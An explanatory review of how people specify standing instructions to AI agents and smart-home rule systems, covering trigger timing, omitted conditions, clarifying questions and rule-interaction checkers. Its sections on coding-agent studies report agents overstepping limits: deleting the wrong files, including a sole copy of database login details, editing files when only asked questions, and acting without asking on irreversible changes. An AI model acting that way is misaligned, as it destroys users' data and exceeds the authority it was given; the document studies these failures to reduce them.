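### Reminders in everyday language

The rule studies gave people fixed triggers to choose from or interpret. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (Chan, Gharat and colleagues, 2026), people describe the moment in their own words. A language model chats with the user about a household reminder until it has established what to remind them about and when. Another model then writes a short program that checks whether the moment has come. The system is designed to run this program at fixed intervals, giving it the time, home sensor readings, and an estimate of what the residents are doing, such as eating or sleeping.

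The program can also store information between runs. In the researchers' example, a reminder goes off when the front door opens while the stove is on. The program detects the event by checking whether the door has gone from closed to open since the last check. It then checks the state, which is whether the stove is on. A language model can therefore produce the event-and-state form without the user knowing about it.

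In the first study, 40 people recruited online each created reminders for six situations. They chose one themselves, and the other five were food forgotten in a microwave, a stove left on, a mother who skips breakfast, washing hands after work, and taking supplements after dinner. The researchers analysed 233 reminders and judged that only 45.5% of the programs matched what the participant ended up asking for.

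Time was the main trigger in 165 of the 233 reminders, and in 82 of the 84 that people invented for themselves. A time trigger is natural for a dentist's appointment, but in the stove scenario many participants chose a time only after the system had rejected the trigger they wanted. In that scenario, 19 interactions began with a request for a reminder before or on leaving the house. The system generally refused the "before" requests because it could not predict when someone was about to leave.

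This differs from confusing events with states. "Before I leave" makes sense to another person, but it refers to an event that hasn't happened yet, and the house may have no sensor that gives advance notice of it. The scoring also hides part of the problem, because the researchers compared each program with the participant's final request. Someone who gave up on "before I leave" and settled for 8 a.m. could count as a success.

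Other requests failed because the program left out part of the timing. One participant wanted a reminder an hour after waking, and the program detected the end of sleep but omitted the hour. For "after dinner", the system could detect eating but could not tell one meal from another, so breakfast might set off the reminder. The system did worst on microwave requests, writing correct programs for 4 of 31. Twelve of those requests needed a sequence of steps, as in "3 minutes after it is done", and the system handled only two of them. It tended to tie the reminder to a microwave sensor regardless of what the user had said about time.

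The researchers then switched to newer models, gave them more precise information about the home, and had the assistant steer users towards moments that the system could detect. If someone mentioned the microwave, it might ask whether the reminder should come when the microwave finished or at a set time. Ten new participants created 60 reminders, and 76.7% of the programs were correct. Correct programs rose to 7 out of 9 in the microwave scenario and 7 out of 8 in the stove scenario. Fewer than half of the reminders now depended mainly on the clock, which suggests that some of the earlier reliance on it came from the system, not the users.

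The improvement was uneven. The share of correct programs for the supplements fell from 22 of 31 to 4 of 9, though nine reminders are too few to conclude much from. The researchers also changed the models, prompts and questions all at once, so the results don't show which change helped. Current models would probably do better than either version. But participants never used their reminders in daily life, so the study can't show how many would have gone off as requested but at an unhelpful moment.

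### Whether the check runs at all

A precise trigger doesn't help if the software fails to check it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break them. The agents could start work without a person through either the half-hourly heartbeat or a cron job, which is a task scheduled for a particular time.

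Both were buggy, and scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire". Some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. An upgrade on February 10 fixed part of the problem, but for much of the study someone had to notice the failure and either restart the job or message the agent to check its email. The machines ran around the clock, so sleep mode did not cause the failures. The researchers were mainly studying security and did not count the failures.

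Missed checks are also hard to notice. When an agent finds nothing to report on a heartbeat, it replies with the code HEARTBEAT_OK, and OpenClaw hides that reply from the user. This sensibly spares the user 48 messages a day saying that all is well, but the user also sees nothing when a check never ran. A visible record of the last completed check would let the user tell the two cases apart.

OpenClaw's developers have since moved the heartbeat into the ordinary job system, so the failures of February may not describe the current version. Later sources focus more on how schedulers should behave than on how often they fail. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that one successful run is poor evidence of reliability, because an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task, and timeouts or model usage limits can interrupt it. This argument supports measuring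 repeated runs but doesn't provide a failure rate.

Some scheduled runs are missed or late by design. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the limits on scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program must be running and idle when a task is due. A recurring task may start late by up to half the time until its next run, capped at 30 minutes. It expires seven days after it is created.

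Suppose someone uses this feature for "Back up Documents every night at 11". The backup might start at 11:20 each night, which is probably fine. It won't start if the user has closed the program. After a week it will run one last time and stop, although the user said "every night". All of this is in the handbook, but a user who has only typed the sentence may not know it.

Developers of schedulers also have to decide whether to treat a clock time as a moment or a period. The scheduler in *Good to Go* (2026), a system for repeating routine agent tasks, checks the time every 60 seconds and can start a task at any check within a five-minute window. That could start the 11 o'clock backup several times, so the developers added a check that the task has not already run that day. Even when the time is fixed, someone has to turn a state (it is about 11) into a single event. If the computer is asleep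 for the whole window, the backup may not run that night at all.

### Making the moment explicit

More careful wording is the easiest remedy. Writing "as soon as usage passes 450 GB" instead of "when the disk is nearly full" takes the user a few seconds and leaves less room for misreading. The studies of "when" and "while" suggest that the choice of conjunction helps, but only to a limited extent. A better conjunction doesn't supply a missing threshold or specify what the agent should do if the disk stays full after the first clear-out.

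Telling the user when the agent will act may help more, but this depends on what the user sees. In both of Chan and colleagues' studies, the assistant restated the reminder and asked the user to confirm it. More than half of the programs in the first study were still wrong. One reason is that the user approved a sentence before the model wrote the program. The confirmation could catch a misunderstanding in the conversation, but not a one-hour delay that the model later left out of the code.

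The agent could give a better read-back by running the finished trigger on last week's disk readings and reporting that it would have cleared the downloads on Tuesday at 2:10 p.m. and again on Thursday at 9:40 a.m. A user who knows nothing about events and states can tell whether that is too often. The method needs a record of past readings, and it won't reveal problems that arise only in situations that didn't occur that week. None of these studies tested the method, so its value is still a reasonable guess.

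The strongest case is for using a clock or a simple script instead of the model to handle timing wherever possible. OpenClaw's template advises users to choose cron when exact timing matters, with "9:00 AM sharp every Monday" as its example, and to group looser periodic checks into the heartbeat. The nightly backup doesn't need a model, because an ordinary scheduler can run the same copying command every night, and many such schedulers don't expire after a week.

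A script can read the disk usage, remember the last reading and apply the threshold. It would start the model only to decide which downloads are old enough to delete, which needs judgement. On the five readings above, the model would run two or three times, or once with the second threshold. A model that checks the disk on every heartbeat runs 48 times a day, usually to find that nothing has changed.

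The invoice example also has two parts. A mail program can report exactly when an email arrives, but deciding whether the email is an invoice takes some understanding of the text. The division is less clear for meetings. A scheduler can mute and unmute notifications at the start and end times in a calendar, but it will get this wrong when a meeting runs over, or when the user has blocked out the whole day for a conference and spends half of it at their desk.

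*Good to Go* takes the division further. The agent carries out a periodic task once, and the system records the steps and replays them later, so the model doesn't have to work them out again. The paper reports a success rate of 99% and a 99% reduction in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Replay suits a report that has the same form every week, but is less suited to the invoices because each new email may need a fresh decision.

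Most users will ask the agent to write the script. It may then make the same sort of mistake as those in Chan and colleagues' study, such as dropping a delay or choosing the wrong sensor. But because the script is fixed, the user can have it tested on old readings before relying on it.

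## Saying everything that is meant

An agent that notices the nearly full disk at the right moment still has to decide which downloads to delete. The instruction "clear out old downloads" doesn't define "old" or list any files to keep. The user may have meant, for example, "installers I've already used, but nothing to do with tax", but not typed it.

An omission like this is a missing condition. Two of the other sample instructions may have gaps too. If the user expects a reminder before each invoice is due, the invoice instruction has a missing action. The instruction to mute notifications during meetings has a missing reversal, because it doesn't include unmuting them afterward.

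Software usually can't find such gaps by reading the instruction, because the instruction is valid without the missing part, as was the rule that left out the basement door. The context can fill some of them. If the Downloads folder contains only used installers, for example, the agent has much less to guess. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and context together don't settle which sequence of actions the user intended.

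### An omission that software can find

Nandi and Ernst (2016), in *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, dealt with an omission that does leave evidence in the rule. They studied openHAB, an open-source home platform whose users write each rule in two blocks. The "when" block lists the triggers, and the "then" block contains a short script, which may test further conditions before it acts.

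One user wrote an "Away rule", apparently so that the house would never be marked as both "away" and "sleeping". The rule runs when the "away" setting changes, and turns "sleeping" off if both are on. But it doesn't run when "sleeping" changes, so if somebody switches "sleeping" on by mistake while the family is away, both settings stay on. Nandi and Ernst describe how this could become a security problem if a second rule turns off visitor alerts whenever the house is marked as "sleeping", because the absent family wouldn't be alerted to a stranger at the door.

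Their tool, TrigGen, looks for such gaps in four steps:

1. It reads the script and lists every device or setting that appears there, since a change in any of them might matter.
2. If the script names a group, such as all the lights, it replaces the group with its members.
3. It removes anything whose value the script never reads before overwriting it, because a change there can't affect what the script does.
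4. It compares the remaining list with the triggers the user wrote and reports any that are missing.

The script of the Away rule reads both settings, but the user listed only "away" as a trigger, so TrigGen reports "sleeping".

Nandi and Ernst ran TrigGen on 96 rules that openHAB users had published. In 77 of the rules (80%), the user had written too few triggers. TrigGen produced a correct list of triggers for 91 rules and failed on the other five because their scripts never mention the device that should start the rule. One of these rules plays a radio station when somebody selects it, but its script refers only to "the command received".

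The 80% figure depends on an assumption about what the people who wrote the rules wanted. Another user's rule turns on the Christmas lamps when the household wakes up, if nobody is marked as away. Nandi and Ernst point out that the lamps stay off when people come home already awake. That is an error if the user wanted the lamps on whenever someone was home and awake, but not if the user wanted them on only in the morning. TrigGen treats every state that the script reads as a possible trigger, although people often use a state only as a condition. For the rule "when I come home, if it is dark, turn on the hall light", it would suggest nightfall as a trigger, and the light could then come on at dusk in an empty house. Nandi and Ernst checked the missing triggers by hand against their own definition but did not ask the people who wrote the rules. The share of rules that failed to do what their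 writers wanted may therefore be lower than 80%.

A missing trigger in TrigGen's sense keeps a rule such as Away from running when something it depends on has changed, whereas a forgotten condition lets a rule run when it shouldn't. TrigGen can detect the missing trigger because the script mentions the thing that changed, but the script contains no trace of a forgotten condition. Palekar and colleagues used "missing trigger" for a rule with a forgotten condition, which turns the porch light off at 11 p.m. while its owner is still out. TrigGen could not suggest adding "and I am home" to that rule, because it treats the script as correct and works out the triggers from it.

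The same check could help with scripts an agent writes for itself. If a script mutes notifications according to the calendar but runs only when a meeting is due to start, a tool like TrigGen could report that the script won't run when somebody moves a meeting. It would not flag a vague phrase such as "old downloads".

### Ending what an instruction starts

A person would understand "While I am in a meeting, mute notifications" to mean that the sound comes back afterwards, and a language model may well infer the same from "while". The instruction "When a meeting starts, mute notifications" makes this harder to infer, although the user probably wants the same thing.

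An agent that infers it should undo the mute after a meeting must still decide which setting to restore. If the user had already muted the computer because a baby was asleep in the next room, the agent should leave it muted when the meeting ends, which it can do only if it saved the earlier setting. The agent must also run then, which might need a second scheduled job.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing half of a rule automatically. Early systems treated this as a recommendation problem and looked for rules that other users often had together, much as Palekar and colleagues proposed. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems*, note that sparse data limited these systems, which also captured little of what the rules meant. Such a system would have few examples to learn from for an unusual device or habit.

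Their own system uses language models to infer the goal behind a user's rules, then works out which other rules the goal requires. If a rule starts the air conditioner above 24°C, the system might infer that the user wants the room between 18°C and 24°C, and add a rule that turns on the heating below 18°C. The guess is reasonable, but the user never mentioned 18°C or heating.

The researchers tested it on 292 cases based on data from IFTTT. In the easiest cases, it supplied 83% of the missing rules, and 13% of the rules it generated were irrelevant. In the hardest, it supplied 70%, compared with 27% for the best competing system, but 40% of its rules were irrelevant and 7% were incorrect. ChatIoT, a more cautious system, only modified the user's existing rules. It added nothing irrelevant or incorrect, but it supplied only 10% of the missing rules. Three experts, not the users, decided which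 rules were missing, so the 70% measures agreement with the experts' idea of a complete home.

### Whether a model can guess the rest

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to a gap in their instructions into three groups: asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, or carrying on without noticing. A stated assumption at least gives the user something to correct. Whether users can rely on an agent's common sense to make up for omissions depends on how often its unstated guesses are right.

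In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing information from tasks that agents could already do. They produced 285 incomplete tasks and ran agents several times on each. They called a gap "benign" if the agents reliably filled it correctly, "divergent" if the results varied, and "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed.

Success depended heavily on what kind of information was missing. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on all 100 tasks, which involved choosing and using software tools. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts passed. When the instructions left out background, such as which team "the team" meant, it still succeeded 92% of the time, though only about a dozen tasks were of this kind. When they left out a limit, threshold or similar requirement, such as the age that counts as "old", it succeeded 37% of the time.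 These figures don't show how often agents guess correctly in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how many tasks of each type to include and a user gets only one attempt.

Pu and colleagues also found that describing a detail vaguely could mislead an agent more than leaving it out. The agent might notice a missing detail and ask about it, but when the detail was replaced with a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color", the agent often made a confident wrong assumption. "Old downloads" is vague in the same way.

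*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the disk instruction. The researchers took 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting stale branches (abandoned lines of work on a program), and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how exactly they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. For each job, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The researchers turned off the agent's requests for permission, then compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

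Agents acted in about 48% to 83% of runs, depending on the model and product. In 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. That amounts to 27% to 46% of all runs.

Vague targets caused most of the trouble. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. Agents can't reliably use common sense to pick one item when several fit the description, so they should have asked. They asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of all runs, depending on the model and product. They acted almost as often when a mistake would have hit a shared system and been irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

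In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agent products to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were junk and two belonged to the project. The fifth, named ".env.old", held the only copy of the login details for a live database. Three of the four agents deleted it, though "old" in a file's name doesn't mean that nobody needs the file.

Qu and colleagues also measured how much a written limit helps. They ran pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never went beyond the task when given this statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Other combinations of product and model showed increases of a similar size. The researchers regard this as a problem for test design, because an agent that has been told its limits no longer has to infer them. For users, the result is good evidence that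 it is worth adding a sentence to state the limits.

But a written limit doesn't always work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user. A prohibition in the instruction file stopped one kind of overreach in two of the three models they tested, but only reduced it in the third. In another scenario the user asked only questions, and the agents edited files in 6 to 31 of 100 cases, depending on the model. Across all the scenarios, though, about seven cases in ten received the lowest possible score for overreach.

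All these rates come from situations that researchers built to expose overreach. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for such situations, reports an average of 19.51%, counting unrequested deletions as well as additions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work instead. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions where a developer had to correct or object to what an agent did. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of these episodes, and the model attributed 44% of the misreadings to a gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. By these figures, incomplete requests led to misread intentions in about 12% of the episodes, which is a substantial share, but most of the trouble had other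 causes.

### Asking too much and too little

Clarifying questions can recover a lot of what the user left out. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 100 software jobs based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Given an incomplete request and no chance to ask questions, the agents completed 5% and 6% of the jobs. When they could question the client, played by another language model, before starting, they completed 39% and 49%. With the full requirements from the outset, they completed 71% and 75%.

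So asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested with questions, completed 67%. But the researchers had told the agents to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether the agents would have asked without that instruction.

Pu and colleagues did leave the choice to the agent. On the 100 tool-using tasks, the models differed widely in how often they asked:

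| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Tasks completed with no chance to ask | Tasks completed with a chance to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt, often more than once, but gained only about as much as the two Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash asked the least and gained the least. It never asked on a set of program repairs.

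When the researchers then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added about nine points. Whether they are worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Most people would happily answer a question to avoid losing their tax papers, but not to choose a folder's name.

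Asking too many questions can also make an agent's work worse. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), the answers bring in irrelevant or unusable information, which offsets whatever the agent learns. The questions also irritate people. Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them to stop.

Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't seem to be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Training may work better. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask clarifying questions did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether a question was needed 84% of the time.

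These studies mostly concern single tasks, but an agent with a standing instruction has a strong reason to ask most of its questions when the user gives the instruction. Someone typing "clear out old downloads" is at the keyboard, and one answer about what "old" means can serve for years. If the agent waits until the disk fills up at 3 a.m., there may be nobody to ask. Some gaps won't be apparent until later, though, such as when a new kind of file appears. In the real client conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, about 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. An unattended agent needs a safe default for such cases, such as leaving the file alone and reporting it.

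### Showing the author test cases

A clarifying question works only if the agent notices the gap in the instruction and the user can state a general answer. Many people would struggle to define an "old" file but could say at once whether they wanted to keep a particular one. *Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such judgements about particular cases.

Botender lets members of an online community design a chat bot together on Discord, a messaging platform. Each of the bot's tasks has a trigger and an action, like a smart-home rule, but members write both in ordinary language. One group told its bot to post a disapproving picture whenever someone said something "questionable or suspicious". People could easily disagree about which messages that covers.

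Botender uses language models to look for three weaknesses in a task: ambiguous phrases, overly narrow wording, and possible harm to the community. For each weakness, one component identifies the phrase responsible, and another writes a message that would expose the problem. The bot replies to that message, and a third component checks whether the reply illustrates the weakness. Members see up to five of the resulting cases and vote on whether the bot behaved well. When someone edits the task, Botender runs the saved cases again so members can see whether the edit has broken something that used to work.

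Kuo and colleagues first asked 90 people to compare Botender's test cases with ordinary ones for the same instructions. Most said Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions, although ratings of individual cases differed only slightly between the sets. Then 31 people on six Discord servers used the system for five days. They deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which the software had generated. Specific cases prompted 59% of their edits, and general concerns prompted 37%. One participant realised that "sometimes I was not writing detailed enough descriptions".

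The trial shows that people will use such cases and revise their instructions in response, though Botender guaranteed some attention to the cases by making members vote on at least one before they could save an edit. The evidence that the instructions improved is weaker, because the field trial had no comparison group and the researchers didn't count how often the finished bots misfired. The bots could only reply to one message at a time, so most mistakes would have been no worse than a misplaced joke.

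An agent with host control could use real files instead of invented messages. Before accepting the disk instruction, it could pick three items from the Downloads folder, such as an installer last opened in March, a two-year-old tax form and a large holiday video, and ask the user which to delete. The answers would probably tell it more than asking for a definition of "old". This extends Botender's method, and Kuo and colleagues did not test it.

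### Matching the remedy to the omission

A static check like TrigGen's takes the user almost no effort, so it is worth running on every script, but it can only work with what the script already mentions. Suggestions drawn from other people's rules work best for missing reversals, since most people who mute something eventually want the sound back. They are much less useful for identifying which files matter to a particular person, and a system that adds its suggestions without asking may create more unwanted rules than useful ones.

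For a missing condition, clarifying questions and test cases are more promising because both draw on what the user knows. A question is quicker when the agent can see exactly what is missing, such as which of two similarly named folders the user means. Test cases are more useful when neither the agent nor the user has noticed the gap, but they can still miss errors. A test case that stops when the meeting begins won't reveal that notifications stay muted afterwards, and the user may overlook a missing action because everything the agent did looks correct.

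After a few such cases, the user might rewrite the disk instruction like this: "When more than 450 GB is in use, move installers in Downloads that I haven't opened for 90 days to the trash. Leave everything else, and send me a list." This is much longer than the original and leaves the agent far less to guess. It could still be incomplete, for example if one of those installers is for a program its maker no longer offers.

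## Checking instructions against one another

Instructions that work well alone can cause problems together. A rule interaction is an effect that arises only because two or more rules are active at once. The four sample instructions already contain several such interactions.

Suppose disk usage is just under the 450 GB threshold when an invoice arrives by email. The agent saves the invoice to Downloads, as instruction 2 requires, which pushes usage over the threshold. That triggers instruction 1, so the agent deletes old downloads, including last spring's invoices. The nightly backup can't restore them because instruction 4 covers only Documents. The agent has followed every instruction, but the user has lost those invoices unless they kept the original emails after the agent saved the attachments.

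Every pair of the four instructions has something in common that could cause a problem:

| Pair | What they share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | the Downloads folder | the agent deletes saved invoices once they are old |
| 1 and 3 | notifications | the user misses a question about what to delete |
| 1 and 4 | disk space | backups stored on the same disk fill it and set off the clear-out |
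| 2 and 3 | notifications | the user misses a question about an unreadable invoice |
| 2 and 4 | the user's records | the backup leaves out the invoices |
| 3 and 4 | notifications | a late meeting hides a warning that the backup failed |

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* instructions, so four instructions make 6 pairs and 30 make 435. A careful person could think through 6 pairs in a few minutes, but almost nobody would go through 435. Checking pairs also isn't enough, because some problems, like the lost invoice, involve three instructions together (1, 2 and 4), and 30 instructions make 4,060 groups of three.

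### Six kinds of interaction

Palekar and colleagues' list of errors included two classes for rules that affect one another, conflict and chaining. Wang, Datta and colleagues divided such problems more finely in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019) and built a tool, iRuler, to find them.

iRuler represents a set of rules as a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Each rule has a point for its trigger, one for its condition and one for its action. Arrows also lead from an action to any trigger it can set off, and to any condition it can switch on or off. When an event occurs, iRuler follows the arrows from the matching trigger. It always continues past triggers and actions, but past a condition only if it is true at that moment. Each route it can follow is a path, *p*, and *P* is the set of all paths.

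In the table, *t*, *c* and *a* are the trigger, condition and action of the rule being checked. The action *a′* undoes *a*, and *b* is another rule's action. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and ∈ means "belongs to".

| Interaction | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | a path leads from the trigger to the action without passing through the condition | ∃ *p* ∈ *P*: *t*, *a* ∈ *p* and *c* ∉ *p* |
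| Condition block | another rule's action always makes the condition false | ∀ *p* ∈ *P*: activate(*b*) ⇒ off(*c*) |
| Action revert | the action leads to its own undoing | ∃ *p* ∈ *P*: activate(*a*) ⇒ activate(*a′*) |
| Action conflict | one trigger leads to both the action and its opposite, in no fixed order | ∃ *p*₁, *p*₂ ∈ *P*: *t*, *a* ∈ *p*₁ and *t*, *a′* ∈ *p*₂ and *p*₁ ⊄ *p*₂ |
| Action loop | the action leads back to itself | ∃ *p* ∈ *P*: activate(*a*) ⇒ activate(*a*) |
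| Action duplicate | two different paths lead to the same action | ∃ *p*₁, *p*₂ ∈ *P*: *a* ∈ *p*₁ and *a* ∈ *p*₂ and *p*₁ ≠ *p*₂ |

The arrow ⇒ has to mean "leads to" here. In ordinary logic every statement implies itself, so every action would count as a loop.

A condition bypass is easy to create by accident. One rule might open the windows when the temperature is above 30°C, but only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. while the owner is home. If an older rule opens them above 30°C with no other conditions, they will still open outside those hours or while the owner is away.

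Condition block also covers a condition that no rule makes true. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that sends a message if there is movement at the door while the alarm is armed, in a home where no rule arms the alarm. But if the owner arms it by hand every evening, the rule works, so the warning is wrong.

An action conflict can also occur when two different triggers coincide. For example, one rule might unlock a door when there is motion, and another might lock it at 11 p.m.

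Two real IFTTT rules formed a loop when used together. One phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in their calendar, and the other added an appointment whenever the user missed a call. A user with both rules who missed one call would keep getting calls while the calendar filled with pointless appointments.

A loop also produces duplicates, but two rules with the same action can produce them without a loop. How much a duplicate matters depends on the action, as with the repeated pizza orders. Wang and colleagues give a second dose of medicine and a second payment as examples of harmful duplicates.

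### Chains through something shared

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which one rule can set off another. In direct chaining, which they call explicit, the first rule's action is the event that triggers the second. For example, one rule unlocks the door, and another sends a message when the door is unlocked. Anyone who reads the two rules side by side can see the connection.

In implicit chaining, the first rule changes something in the surroundings that the second rule measures, as when a heater warms a room until another rule opens the windows. (A burglar who knew about such a chain could use it to get in, which is a security problem in its own right.)

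Chaining through the surroundings seems rare among published IFTTT rules, but IFTTT mostly connects online services, which don't affect the physical surroundings. Of the 315,393 rules that Wang and colleagues collected, about 65% had an action that could directly set off another rule, and only 3.2% could do so through the surroundings. A later study by Yu and colleagues asked 23 people to write rules for an imaginary home full of devices. Of 55 problems the researchers examined, 23 were chains through something that changes slowly, such as temperature. Participants tended to write separate rules for turning a heater or air conditioner on and off, which left gaps in which other rules could interfere.

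An agent that works on a computer also has shared surroundings. Disk space is much like room temperature. Many tasks change it slightly, one instruction has the agent measure it, and most of the instructions that affect it never mention it.

### What the 66% figure measures

Using iRuler, Wang and colleagues found at least one potential vulnerability in 66% of the rule sets they tested, but this does not mean that 66% of homes have a problem.

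IFTTT publishes its users' rules, which it calls applets, along with the number of people who have installed each one. It doesn't publish which applets each person has active, so the researchers had to invent plausible sets. For the 66% figure, they weighted each applet by its number of installations and took a random walk through the graph from a random starting point, collecting rules as they went. They tested sets of 2 to 60 rules.

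Several features of this method probably push the figure up. A walk along the graph's connections would tend to collect rules that can affect one another, whereas a real user's rules might be unrelated, such as one for the porch light and another for work email. The researchers also couldn't see the conditions in the applets' code, so they assumed that any action that could set off a trigger always would. They made the same assumption about physical effects, treating every heater as if it always warmed the room enough to matter. The most common finding was duplicate actions, many of which are harmless.

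A separate analysis gives some idea of how much duplicates matter. When the researchers assumed that all of each author's published applets were active, nearly every author had at least one interaction. With duplicates excluded, about one in five authors with ten or more active rules would have one.

The true figure could also be higher than 66%. The conditions were hidden, so Wang and colleagues could not test for two of the six kinds of interaction, condition bypass and condition block. The result still shows that popular rules, each written for a sensible purpose, can easily combine badly.

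The same tests show why reading through rules is a poor way to find these problems. Most loops involved two or three rules, but one loop in a set of 30 rules involved nine. In another set, one rule armed an alarm at 10 a.m. and kept it armed until the owner's phone joined the home Wi-Fi. A second rule turned the Wi-Fi off at 9:55. The alarm would then arm itself while the owner was home, although the Wi-Fi rule doesn't mention an alarm.

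### How a checker finds and repairs a problem

Software can find a nine-rule loop without examining every possible group of nine. It first works out which rules can directly trigger which others. For 30 rules, this takes at most 870 tests, because either rule in each of the 435 pairs might trigger the other. It then follows these connections to look for a route that returns to its starting point.

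Conditions make this harder, because a connection may hold only when the home is in a certain state. A home with 30 on/off devices has more than a billion possible states. Checkers deal with this by combining two methods.

A constraint solver checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Given "below 16°C" and "above 24°C" for the same room, it reports that no temperature fits both, so two rules that require them can't run at the same time. A model checker starts from one state of the home and explores the states that rules, people and the weather could lead to, looking for one that breaks a given property, such as "the heater is off when nobody is home". If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there, known as a counterexample. Wang and colleagues limit how many steps iRuler looks ahead, to 15 in one example, so that search would miss a problem that took 16 steps to appear.

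Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TAPFixer*, describe a checker that also writes repairs. One of their examples has three rules:

- If the temperature falls below 16°C, turn on the heater.
- If it rises above 20°C, open the window.
- If it rises above 24°C, turn off the heater.

On a cold day, the heater warms the room to 20°C, the window opens, and the cold air may keep the room from ever reaching 24°C. The heater then stays on, even if everyone leaves. TAPFixer handles the case in five steps:

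1. It builds a model of the temperature, the heater, the window and whether anyone is home. The rules mention only 16, 20 and 24 degrees, so the model covers a narrow range, from 15 to 25. In the model, the heater warms the room by one degree in 10 to 15 minutes, and an open window can cool it at the same rate.
2. It checks the property that the heater should turn off when nobody is home. The counterexample begins at 22°C with the heater on, the window open and the user at home. The user leaves, and the heater stays on.
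3. It reverses the property, so that the heater should be *on* when nobody is home. It also expands the model to include conditions and actions that the rules could have contained but didn't. Then it looks for a counterexample to the reversed property. Any such counterexample shows an empty house with the heater off, as the user wanted.
4. It reads the repair from that counterexample. Here the repair adds a rule that turns the heater off when the user leaves, and it adds the condition "the user is at home" to the first rule.
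5. It rejects repairs that nobody could carry out, such as making the weather warmer. It puts the remaining repair into the original model and checks that again.

The third step is clever because the software finds a repair with the same search that found the fault. But the repair addresses only the stated property. While the user is at home, the heater can still run with the window open unless another property rules that out.

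Yu and colleagues tested TAPFixer on groups of 15 to 30 rules drawn from 1,177 published ones, using 53 properties. It repaired 85.11% of the violations it found across all tests, and 86.65% when they grouped the properties by situation, such as nobody being home. Some repairs failed because of errors in the constraint solver, and others because the expanded model grew too large. On benchmark sets of 21 rules, checking and repair took about 1.5 to 4.5 minutes, which is fast enough to do whenever somebody adds a rule.

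The comparisons with other tools depend heavily on what each tool can represent. TAPInspector, an earlier checker by two of the same researchers, models delays as well as commands. It found the problem in 20 of 21 detection cases, and TAPFixer found all 21. TAPInspector missed a case that TAPFixer's developers had written themselves, in which a water valve opens for ten minutes although a large fire might need fifteen.

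Yu and colleagues also compared TAPFixer's repairs with those of AutoTap, a tool that writes and repairs rules to satisfy properties its users choose. AutoTap failed far more often, but about half of its failures occurred because it could not represent a device or a measurement. Failures that the researchers attributed to the repair methods were much closer, at 24.57% for AutoTap and 20.93% for TAPFixer. TAPFixer's better description of the home therefore seems to have helped at least as much as its better algorithm.

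### Whether users agree that something is wrong

A checker is useful only if people want the problems it reports fixed. Yu and colleagues' results on this look very encouraging. They showed each of their 23 participants nine violations with proposed repairs, and the participants agreed with the repair in 195 of 207 cases (94%). Agreement rose to 99% after the researchers explained the results to those who had disagreed. The first figure is the better measure, since a real user won't have a researcher there to argue for the repair.

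McCall and colleagues found much less enthusiasm in their survey. They gave 273 of their 447 participants descriptions of patterns that checkers flag, and asked how often they would want to avoid them. Only 41% said they would always want to avoid rules that might trigger together and do opposite things, and 31% said the same about loops. For every pattern, at least half said they would want to avoid it only "rarely" or "sometimes".

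Yu and colleagues' participants judged particular sets of rules, each of which broke a stated property, while McCall and colleagues' participants judged general patterns, some of which are often useful. For example, a rule that turns on the hall light when the front door unlocks forms a chain with any rule that unlocks the door, and the owner may have intended that chain. People may care more about an unwanted result than about the arrangement of rules that produced it.

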